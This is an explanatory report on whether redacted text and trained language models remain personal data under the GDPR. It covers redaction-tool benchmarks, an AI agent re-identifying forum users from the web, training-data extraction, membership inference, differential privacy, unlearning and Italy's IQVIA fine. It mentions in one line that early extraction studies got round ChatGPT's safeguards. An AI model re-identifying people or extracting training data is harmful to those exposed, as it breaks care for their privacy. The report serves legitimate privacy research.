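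Nobody knows where the 20,000 are, and legally this matters more than how many there are. Because the hospital cannot separate the affected notes from the rest, the EDPB's draft treats all million notes as personal data, including the roughly 980,000 clean ones.

A leftover identifier does not always identify anyone. "Jana" alone, or a common full name in a country of ten million, may not be enough to find the person. If the hospital replaced the other 1.98 million identifiers with believable invented ones, any particular name in the notes would have only a 1% chance of being real, which is too low for a stranger to act on. This may protect patients more than raising recall by another half a percentage point. It fails against a reader who already knows that a certain person was a patient, because that reader can recognise the real name by the matching illness next to it.

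### From court cases to RAT-Bench

For a long time, researchers tested these tools mostly on American hospital notes and lists of names. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Øvrelid and Papadopoulou (2022) published 1,268 English-language judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had marked every personal detail, labelled it as a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier, and linked mentions of the same person. Recall could then be measured separately for the two kinds of identifier. A person counts as protected only if the tool masks every mention.

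Recall gives every detail the same weight. A tool that removes a person's sex and the mention of California but leaves the exact date of birth, the most identifying of the three, can still score well. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether people could still be identified after tools had processed the text.

In one study, researchers took 100 profiles from American census data and picked five quasi-identifiers for each, such as date of birth, occupation and marital status. They added one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or address. A language model then wrote a medical conversation, a chatbot session or a meeting transcript around each profile. One version gave the details in standard form, another gave them in an unusual form, such as slang or odd formatting, and a third only implied the quasi-identifiers. The researchers ran the texts through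 twelve tools for removing identifiers, then had another model, GPT-4.1, try to recover the details. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or if fewer than five Americans were likely to share the recovered quasi-identifiers.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
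| Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt by Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of the twelve tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

When identifiers were written in standard form, the tools usually removed names and numbers, so most of the remaining risk came from quasi-identifiers. When identifiers were written in unusual forms, direct identifiers caused most of the name detectors' failures. Azure did best partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text.

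The rates are too high for an average message because Krčo and colleagues chose only people whose details already made them nearly unique. That group would include Jana's son but not a customer who lost a suitcase. But the rates could be too low for a stronger attacker, since the one tested was an older model that could not search the web. Krčo and colleagues also tried a newer model, GPT-5, but it often refused to guess.

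They also tested the method with an attacker and an editor, and its results depended on the list of attributes it was given to look for. With the exact list, only 2% of people remained identifiable in standard-form text. With five attributes from that list, the rate was 44%, and with the general list that Presidio uses, it was 56%. Nobody has the exact list for real messages, because nobody knows in advance which details, such as a choir trip, will help identify someone.

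### Recent audits

The ranking of tools changes with the text. Burkin compared his own tool with others on nursing notes, on discharge summaries and on search queries that a language model had written, and the table shows recall with precision in brackets:

| Tool | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries | Synthetic queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's tool, set for high recall | 98.9% (54%) | 95.3% (96%) | 99.7% (97%) |
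| Stanford/Penn, a trained clinical model | 96.1% (64%) | 73.8% (98%) | 99.7% (98%) |
| deid, rules and word lists | 97.3% (73%) | 92.1% (96%) | 85.9% (95%) |
| Philter, rules and word lists | 91.5% (7%) | 99.4% (72%) | 96.7% (94%) |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% (59%) | 28.8% (96%) | 70.2% (97%) |

The rule-based deid did as well as any other tool on the nursing notes, which its makers had used to develop it. The Stanford/Penn model's score dropped by more than 20 points on the discharge summaries, almost entirely because of names. Burkin had generated those names to fill gaps in the original data, so the model might do better on real summaries. He had also adjusted his own tool on similar notes but ran the others without adjustment, which favours his.

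Walia and colleagues collected real police reports from across the United States and counted a report as a failure if any name remained. Presidio left at least one name in 71% of 1,067 narratives, and OpenAI Privacy Filter did so in 67%. GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool run on the larger model GPT-5.4, failed on 23%, and the team's own tool, bc2, failed on 2%. They had improved bc2 on the same reports, so the 2% is probably somewhat too low. California prosecutors who used bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete removal in 0.7% of reports, but busy prosecutors may not have reported every failure.

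Commercial services also vary in how well they find identifiers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to train document classifiers. It reports that, in a sample of 1,773 documents, Presidio found 97% of those containing an American social security number, Google's service 93% and Amazon's 77%. Azure's service, which had been the best tool in RAT-Bench, found 70%. Even though social security numbers are among the most regular identifiers, the auditors ended up marking the documents by hand.

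Identifiers are harder to remove from scans than from typed text because software has to read the page first. In *LeakageBench* (2026), a set of 500 page images with nearly 12,000 marked details, the best system leaked at least one critical detail on 96.8% of the pages that contained any. The rate is high partly because a single missed detail is enough for a page to count as leaked. Pages in the set have 24 marked details on average, and a tool that found each one with 95% probability would still leak something on about 71% of such pages.

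People who mark identifiers by hand overlook the same insider terms that software does, so measured recall can be too high. In the Texas notes, the language models removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and found that all were real identifiers, such as codes for operating rooms. Palacios and colleagues then marked such terms in the ten notes with the most disagreement, and the recall of the basic prompt on those notes fell from 97% to 85%, although the model's output had not changed. The drop across all 100 notes would be smaller.

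### Matching text to people

Even if a tool removed every listed identifier, the text would still contain clues to the person's identity. Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine*, gave GPT-3 machine-anonymised descriptions of British celebrities and asked it for the names. In the description of Mick Jagger, the tool had masked his name, band and birth date, but the text still described a singer known for his dancing and stage presence, whose dancing had inspired another band's song. Most readers could identify him from that without a language model.

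A hospital can sometimes use its own database to identify patients from notes that contain none of the listed identifiers. In *DIRI* (2024), a system used such notes to match 9% of patients to their records in a database of several thousand. An outsider without that database could not have done this, so the result bears most directly on whether the hospital itself can call its notes anonymous.

The newest experiments use only the open web to identify people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search who they were. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The group also tested the agent on 33 interviews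 with scientists, from a set that Anthropic had published after partial redaction. It correctly identified nine scientists by the researchers' own judgement, got two wrong, and otherwise abstained or refused.

In a separate test with a fixed pool of candidates, language models matched 45% of Hacker News users to the right LinkedIn profile, and only 1% of their answers were wrong. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack that identified people from their film ratings, matched 0.1%.

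People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that they are easier to find than most. These people also wrote many posts, while a refund message has two sentences. For the travel company, the cost is the more useful figure. At $1 to $4 a message, trying all 200,000 would cost $200,000 to $800,000, well above the €20,000 in the earlier example. Someone curious about a single message would pay only a few dollars.

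Evidence on re-identification is mixed. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg et al., 2025) cites a study in which language models seldom identified the parties in Swiss court decisions because the court had anonymised the decisions well. The researchers used earlier models and expected the risk to grow.

Models can also infer a trait without a name. Walia and colleagues tested how well a model could tell from a police report whether the arrested person was white, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.82 with the full report and 0.70 without the details that Californian law requires prosecutors to hide, such as names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race. When addresses, neighbourhoods and hairstyles were also removed, it scored 0.63. Race is special-category data under the GDPR, so an inference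 like this about an identifiable person would matter in Europe too.

### Damage to the text, and other languages

Every tool also removes text it should have kept. A general-purpose name detector mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts in the Texas notes for names, and only about a third of its removals were correct. In the Oxford study, a small model reached 99% recall with 8% precision, so it removed about twelve harmless words for every identifier. Such a tool is close to useless, because deleting all the text would give 100% recall. Better tools can remove much less ordinary text. Burkin's, set for high recall, removed 0.6% of it in the nursing notes, but even that is a problem if the missing words are diagnoses.

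How much damage to the text is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone studying refund times needs dates, for example, while someone sorting complaints by subject does not. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust anonymisation to the purpose automatically. The user states what to protect and what to keep, and provides a way of measuring both. A language model anonymises sample texts by following a short instruction, then uses the results to propose a better one. The process keeps the instructions that do well on one aim without losing too much on the other, and the user can choose among them.

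The tests covered five kinds of text, including court cases, chatbot prompts and medical exam questions. In the medical task, the cleaned case descriptions still had to lead to the right diagnosis. Open models running locally did about as well as larger commercial ones. The method can only protect against what it measures, so if the measuring program checks only for names and ages, the chosen instruction may leave in other identifying details, such as a choir trip.

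Simpler tuning can also work. When Palacios and colleagues added four kinds of local identifier to one model's instruction, the model caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had previously missed, but its precision fell from 88% to 81%. Adding examples of what not to remove raised precision to 83%. None of the 14 set-ups with several models or several passes beat one good instruction overall.

Most of these tests used English text. Krčo and colleagues repeated part of their testing on 50 Spanish and 50 Chinese texts, with the details in standard form. Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. Azure and GPT-4.1 each did about equally well in all three languages.

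Czech names change form with their role in the sentence, a difficulty that English mostly lacks. In a Czech version of the refund message, Jana Nováková would appear as "Janu Novákovou" and Brno as "Brně", and software that searches for the exact names in the booking file would miss both. In *REDACT* (2026), a set of synthetic records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal detail, the best model scored 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall and precision. In *RedactionBench* (2026), which uses 200 real documents and a different measure, the best score was 0.71. Both are well below the scores of the same kinds of model on English hospital notes, where the identifiers are more predictable.

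### Scores and the legal test

A recall of 99% means that a tool found nearly all the identifiers on a particular list in a particular set of texts. The legal question is whether anyone can identify a person, which recall does not measure. Removing the name, town and date from the refund message gives 100% recall on the listed identifiers, but the choir teacher still recognises the boy. If a tool misses the name "Jana" in a message with no other identifiers, its recall is zero, yet the message probably identifies nobody.

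Re-identification tests are closer to the legal question, but they are better at proving that text is personal than that it is anonymous. If an agent can identify the boy for $4, the means to identify him exist and the text is personal data. If the agent fails, the result covers only that model, in that month, with the information then online, and leaves out what a neighbour or a hacker might know. Researchers also have to choose what level of risk counts as safe. Following British health guidance, Krčo and colleagues accepted a chance of up to one in five of picking the right person, a threshold they call lenient. Under the EDPB's draft, the chance must be insignificant, and it is hard to see how 20% could qualify.

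NAV reports that scholars still disagree about whether free text can meet the GDPR's standard for anonymisation. It describes that standard as complete and irreversible removal, which is stricter than the draft's test of insignificant risk. Under the draft, heavily generalised messages can probably pass, but lightly masked ones seldom will.

A company has to test a tool on its own text, because the tool's results on other text are a poor guide to how it will perform there. To be 95% confident that no more than 20 of the travel company's 200,000 messages are identifiable, reviewers would have to check about 28,000 of them, not 400, and recognise nobody. At 20 seconds per message, which is too short to search for a fundraising page, this would take one person about four weeks.

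## Whether a language model itself contains personal data

Suppose the travel company skips that checking, trains an assistant on all 200,000 messages, and then deletes them. It still has the model, a file of several billion numbers called weights or parameters. If the file is personal data, the GDPR covers storing it, copying it to a cloud server and giving it to a partner, and Jana Nováková can ask the company to erase her son's data from it. If it isn't, the GDPR covers only what people type into the assistant and what it writes back.

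### The Hamburg argument

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded that a language model file is not personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) bases this conclusion on how a model handles text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the weights, which express how likely each token is to follow others in a given context. The finished model tends to put "ller" after "Mü", but it has no entry for Mia Müller. In the cases where the CJEU had found personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, the information pointed to a particular person or their property, which a token does not do. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 because it considered a model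 comparable to a statistical report.

The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had made models repeat personal details from their training text. It argued that a model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and that checking for this requires the training data, which few outsiders have. Such attacks also take so much expertise, time and money that they may count as disproportionate effort, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

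The token argument would also imply that text files and compressed files contain no personal data, because no single letter relates to anyone and a compressed file contains no readable names. Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone can get the information back. The authority correctly pointed out that, unlike an encrypted file, a model has no key that restores all of its training text, but extracting a single diagnosis is enough to harm someone.

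The argument about effort was better, but it has weakened since. One research team had reported extracting ChatGPT's training data for $200, and the authority objected that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. AI agents can now do part of the skilled work. Someone curious about one person also doesn't need terabytes of text, because he can ask the model about her and check the answer against what he already knows. The point about coincidence still holds, and the best recent measurements account for it.

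### The EDPB's case-by-case test

The EDPB gave a different answer in December 2024, at the request of the Irish authority. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and encoded information can relate to a person even if the connection is not visible. A model built to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Authorities have to decide case by case whether other models are anonymous.

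A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that anyone will extract personal data directly from it or obtain them, on purpose or by accident, through queries. This must hold for every person whose data went into the model. As with text, the assessment covers all means reasonably likely to be used.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. Authorities look at which sources it left out of the training data, whether it removed personal data before training, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how it tested the model against attacks. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the documents do not convince the authority, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. An internal assistant that only employees can use may need less testing than a model that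 anyone can download.

The weakness of this test is the phrase "any data subject". The developer of a model trained on much of the web would have to show that the risk is insignificant for the most exposed person out of perhaps billions, and the EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". In practice, most such models probably count as personal data under this test, although the EDPB declined to say so in general. There is still a sound reason to cover every data subject, since a low average risk doesn't help a person whose address the model reveals.

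Not all other German authorities share Hamburg's position. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Baden-Württemberg's authority accepts that a person may be identifiable from the numbers in an AI system, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

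*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on the perspective of the people who write the prompts and those who can see the output. This fits the CJEU's later *SRB* judgment, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The assistant could be personal data for the travel company, which has the weights and the booking file, while a customer with only a chat window might have no realistic way of learning anything about Jana's son.

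### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A language model predicts the next token, and each training step makes the text it processes a little more probable. A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage a much higher probability than it would have without training on it. Extraction means prompting the model to output a memorised passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers prompt the model with 50 tokens from the training data and check whether its next 50 match the original.

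For the refund message, the company could enter "Refund for Jana Nováková, please. Our son, 9, started". A model that has memorised the message continues with "chemotherapy in Brno on 3 May", while one that has learned only how customers write might continue with "feeling ill on Monday".

Membership inference means working out whether a text was in the training data. The attacker already has the text, or a guess at it, and checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar text it never trained on. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines give the example of data generated from a rowing club's members. Anyone who infers that Alex's details were in the original data learns that Alex belongs to the club. If the travel company trained a model only on medical refunds, membership would reveal that somebody in the family was ill. Membership inference also helps with extraction.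 An attacker has the model generate a lot of text and keeps the passages to which it assigns a suspiciously high probability. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) traces this method back to the early studies.

### How much models memorise

Those early studies, from 2021 to 2023, extracted hundreds of training passages from one model and later gigabytes of training data from several, partly by getting round ChatGPT's safeguards. They found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage is repeated, and prompt length. Estimates of the share of training passages memorised ranged from 0.1% to 10%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cautions that these are averages for particular models and extraction methods.

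Many of those studies had no proper control for guessable text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training ended. Each time they gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether it continued word for word:

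| Length of the continuation | Passages from the training data | Rate expected for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens was therefore text that a good model can guess. This matters for personal data because an address or a diagnosis is often shorter than 10 tokens. If a chatbot gives someone's correct diagnosis, that alone is weak evidence that it memorised the diagnosis.

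Averages also hide large differences between documents. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on books from its training data, using newer books by the same authors as controls. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be reliably extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting the book's least probable memorised passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

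Memorised text may still matter legally even if nobody can extract it. It may be legally harmless in the hands of someone who has only a chat window, but a person with the weights can calculate the probability the model assigns to "chemotherapy", "dialysis" and "surgery" after the beginning of Jana's message, and compare the three. Confirming a guess this way takes seconds.

Training has improved since the early studies. Each newer generation of Google's open Gemma models repeats less of its training text, which *VaultGemma* (2025) attributes to changes in architecture and training. But extraction methods have improved too, and passages repeated in the training data remain a problem. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined models given further training on a smaller set of texts, as the travel company would do. Extraction rose sharply once a passage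 had occurred often enough, but the number of occurrences needed varied a lot between models and even between training runs. So a developer cannot rely on someone else's tests to decide how many copies of a passage are safe.

Customer emails contain a lot of repeated text because most email programs quote the earlier messages in every reply. If Jana and the company exchange six more emails, her first message may occur seven times in the archive.

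### With and without one person's data

Paragraph 71 of the EDPB's draft guidelines compares A(D) with A(D′), where D includes one person's records and D′ leaves them out. The same comparison works for a language model if A is the training. The company would train one model on all its messages and another on all except those about Jana's son, then ask both the same questions. If both answer that a child who misses a trip because of treatment in Brno may have cancer, the conclusion comes from general patterns. If only the first model produces "chemotherapy" and "3 May", those details come from his data.

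The EDPB prefers to trace directly how a conclusion was reached, and suggests the comparison for processes that are too opaque, which include training a language model. If the original data no longer exist, the holder can try to show that the same conclusion would follow from general knowledge. Prompting a model with what one knows about a person to learn more about them also counts as drawing an inference.

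Few companies could run the comparison for everybody. A company with 85,000 customers would need 85,000 extra models. Training also involves chance, so even two models trained on the same data differ, and the company would need several models with the boy's messages and several without them to see what the messages changed. Differential privacy avoids these comparisons with a proven limit, covering all records at once, on how much any one record can affect the model.

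A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attack that would succeed 1% of the time on a model trained without Jana's message can succeed at most 7.4% of the time on a model trained with it.

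Another way to read ε is as a guessing game, which *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes for a single round of training. The attacker knows both datasets and all the settings, and has to work out which dataset produced the result. If he starts with even odds, and leaving δ aside, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty he can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
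| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do less well. But an ε of 8, which researchers often use, guarantees very little by itself.

### Training with clipped and noised gradients

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is called DP-SGD. *Gradient Transformer* (2026) outlines the procedure:

1. The program draws a random batch of training passages.
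2. For each passage separately, it calculates a gradient, the set of small changes to the weights that would make that passage more probable.
3. It shrinks any gradient above a fixed length to that length, so an unusual message cannot pull harder than an ordinary one. This is called clipping.
4. It combines the clipped gradients and adds random noise, whose size depends on the clipping limit.
5. It changes the weights by the noisy average.
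6. A calculation called a privacy accountant adds up what all the steps together could reveal, which gives the final ε and δ.

The best-known model trained entirely in this way is Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. Each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 passages, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. If the limit is 1, a detail in one passage can shift the total by at most 1, which is hard to distinguish from the noise, while a pattern shared by 50,000 passages can shift it by up to 50,000. The model therefore learns how people write refund requests, but hardly anything that appears in only one request.

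### Where the two tests diverge

The comparison in paragraph 71 removes all data about a person, but VaultGemma's guarantee, with an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The same document could appear in its training data up to seven times, with each copy counted separately.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) makes the same point about a different training method. It protects one prompt, and the protection weakens as a person contributes more of them. The standard formula for groups of records shows how quickly this happens with VaultGemma's figures. The last column assumes a long passage that nobody could guess, and it applies however often the attacker asks:

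| Sequences containing the passage | Limit on the ratio (e^ε) | Highest chance of extracting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 3 | 403 | 1 in 140 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 48,000 |
| 10 | 485 million | 1 in 120 |
| 13 | 196 billion | no limit |

The true risk may be much lower, and a finer calculation might extend the guarantee somewhat. But the guarantee for a single sequence proves nothing about the risk to someone who appears in dozens of documents, such as a local politician or a frequent complainer.

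A developer can instead apply the guarantee to each user, so that D′ leaves out everything one customer wrote. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls this perhaps the most meaningful choice for text, and it is common in industry, but it does not protect secrets that several users mention. Jana may write about her son, and so may his grandmother, who booked the flight, and the choir teacher, who organised the trip. If D′ leaves out one person's messages, it still contains those of the other two. The boy is not a user, and to apply the legal test exactly, the company would have to find every message about him, which is the same problem as finding identifiers in free text.

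In other respects differential privacy is stricter than the law. It protects against an attacker who knows nearly all the training data and holds the weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that users of a deployed model see only its outputs, so developers reduce the model's quality to protect against access that nobody has. A model without any mathematical guarantee could therefore be anonymous for people who can only query it. This argument is weaker for a model that anyone can download, and weights can also leak. The EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well.

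The law also has no equivalent of ε. The EDPB names differential privacy as evidence that a model may be anonymous but does not set a value for ε. A rise from 1% to 7.4% in an attacker's chance of success might be insignificant if the attacker is trying to learn someone's favourite holiday destination, but unacceptable if the attacker is trying to learn that a child has cancer.

### What the guarantee costs

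VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. In June 2026 Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used it as Google's example that the method works at production scale. On standard tests it scores about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019:

| Test, in % | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without the guarantee | GPT-2 1.5B |
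|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap arises instead because VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. According to *VaultGemma*, Google Research's announcement of the model, training also becomes less stable and needs much larger batches and more computation.

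Google tested about a million training passages and found no memorisation in VaultGemma, as expected from the guarantee for passages that occur once. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested about 14,500 harder cases, passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of web text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

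The study did not test unseen passages for comparison, so some matches may be text that a model could predict without having memorised it. However, one match was the second half of a long random-looking code, which no model could predict. In a smaller test, 2 of 200 simple prompts such as "Email address of Mark is" produced details of a real person, though Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that these came from the training data.

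Private training also makes models less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-J further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some on AI topics that were new to it, and then had it write articles on those topics. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. With an ε of 16, 33.8% were correct, a difference that was not statistically significant. With an ε of 8, 31.6% were correct, about the same as before the training. A privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the data.

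That is what the method is meant to do for Jana's son, but the models made more false statements instead of simply leaving out what they had not learned. An assistant trained this way might be less likely to reveal his chemotherapy and more likely to invent an illness for another customer, which would be inaccurate personal data.

Few companies would train a model from scratch. More realistically, they would take an existing one and use differential privacy only when training it further on their own messages. Google has done this with models of several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026). The privacy guarantee then covers only the company's messages. Anything the original model memorised from the web stays in it, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

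### Erasing a person from a model

If the model is personal data, Jana can ask the company to erase her son from it, provided one of the grounds in Article 17 applies, for example that the company used his data unlawfully. Article 17 does not exempt a company just because erasure is expensive. Under the Hamburg view, she could only ask the company to erase what users type in and what the assistant answers.

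The only reliable way to remove the influence of her message from the weights is to train again without it. The travel company could do this if it kept a copy of the original model and repeated only the further training on its own messages. A developer that trained on trillions of words could not feasibly retrain for each request.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining the model from scratch. Typically, the developer briefly trains the model further in the opposite direction, so that the passage becomes less probable, or teaches it to give a different answer. This works for the prompts the developer tries, but a different wording or further training on related text may bring the passage back. The method can also damage related knowledge, such as which hospitals are in Brno.

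The result is also hard to check. As Cooper and colleagues stress, failing to extract a passage is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. The natural standard is the comparison in paragraph 71, between the altered model's behaviour and that of a model that never had the boy's data. But the company would have to train that second model to make the comparison, and could then use it instead of the altered one. The test also requires the original message, which Jana has asked to have deleted.

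Many developers instead add a filter that blocks certain answers. Filters are inexpensive and quick to add, but they leave the weights unchanged, so they don't protect against someone who has a copy of the model. A filter for "Jana Nováková" would also block answers about every other woman of that name, and the company would have to keep her name on a list for the filter to work.

The EDPB mentions output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data as extra safeguards that can help a developer relying on legitimate interests. It also suggests letting people report that a model has repeated their data, and how to reproduce the output, so that the developer can look for a suitable unlearning technique. It does not state that any of these measures is enough to satisfy an erasure request.

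### Models trained unlawfully

An authority that finds unlawful training can order the developer to delete the part of the dataset it used unlawfully, in addition to imposing a fine. If that is impossible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as this is proportionate. The factors the EDPB lists for judging proportionality include technical and financial feasibility, the risk to people and the gravity of the infringement. An authority may also take into account that the developer could retrain the model. How unlawful training affects later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it.

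The EDPB gives no general rule for the case where the travel company trained its assistant without a legal basis, the weights still contain personal data, and the company runs the assistant itself. If the company relies on legitimate interests for running the assistant, the unlawful training counts against it when an authority weighs those interests, partly because customers would not expect such a use. If the authority has ordered the company to delete the data, the company cannot keep using them in the model.

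If the company instead bought the model from a developer that trained it unlawfully, it has to assess the model before using it. It should ask where the training data came from, whether they were exposed in a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the assessment has to be. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. Hamburg's data protection authority takes the view that a buyer is not responsible for the developer's violations.

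The third situation is a model that was trained unlawfully but made anonymous before anyone used it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, but new personal data that users type in remain protected. The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous. Authorities can still fine the developer for the training and order corrective measures, though critics could object that it gets to keep the product. The exception also gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, prohibits the use of data processed in violation of the rules.

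The opinion covers only training that lacked a legal basis under Article 6. The EDPB expressly excluded special-category data, so it did not decide what happens to a model if the training had a legal basis but no Article 9 exception covered the health details. A company whose customers write about chemotherapy is more likely to face this second problem.

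## What regulators have penalised in practice

In September 2026 Italy's Garante fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over a patient database that the company considered anonymous. Regulators have rarely tested such a claim in detail, and some of the problems in this case came from free text. Regulators have fined few chatbot makers, and a court has annulled the best-known fine, against OpenAI.

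### From the doctor's computer to the database

IQVIA Solutions Italy is the Milan subsidiary of an American group that analyses health data for drug makers and researchers. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, describes how records reached its database, Longitudinal Patient Data. About 800 family doctors belonging to SIMG, a scientific society, took part in a research project. They all used the same software to run their practices, and IQVIA paid for an add-on that copied patient records out of it. Each doctor got the software free and promised in return to supply accurate data continuously.

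The add-on sent the records to a temporary database. SIMG received an extract every six months for its own research. IQVIA converted a second copy to its own format, applied further privacy measures and loaded the result into its main database. Drug companies commissioned studies based on it but received only reports with aggregated figures.

The database covered about a million patients, with records going back to 2001. According to the Garante's press release, reproduced in imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026), it contained each patient's year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, tests and vaccinations, as well as location data. A code replaced each patient's name.

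Doctors stopped sending data to IQVIA from 2023, probably because of a case against another company. In June of that year the Garante fined Thin Srl, which ran a similar project, €15,000. According to Enforcement Tracker, an online database of GDPR fines, a family doctor had complained about an add-on that was supposed to anonymise patient data automatically. A Milan court gave judgment in the Thin case in May 2024. IQVIA's database received no new records after these decisions. The company kept using the old ones for existing and new studies, but less than before. The Garante's inspectors visited IQVIA in April 2025.

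### The patient code and the score of 3

The code was produced by hashing, a calculation that turns an identifier into an unreadable string. The same identifier always gives the same string, so each patient kept one code for years, and everything that happened to that patient was filed under it. According to Hennis (2026) in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, the Garante answered that hashing makes an identifier unreadable but leaves the record as unique as it was.

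IQVIA had also commissioned two assessments that rated the risk of re-identification as low. One used k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on a chosen set of details, usually those that an outsider might know. In this invented extract, k is 3 for sex, year of birth and area:

| Code | Sex | Year of birth | Area | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a | F | 1961 | Pavia | asthma 2009, broken hip 2016 |
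| c20e | F | 1961 | Pavia | diabetes 2012 |
| 91bd | F | 1961 | Pavia | flu vaccination 2019 |

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, objected that k-anonymity protects only the columns that the assessor chose. If records are grouped by sex, town and birth year, someone who knows only that a woman from Pavia was born in 1961 can't tell which row is hers. But a neighbour who also remembers that she broke her hip can find her row and learn that she has asthma.

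The assessment had produced a final risk value of 3, which IQVIA called a low threshold. If that figure was k, it gave poor protection even on the chosen columns, because an outsider would have a one-in-three chance of picking the right row. Krčo and colleagues used a limit of one in five in their tests of redaction tools, and they called that limit lenient.

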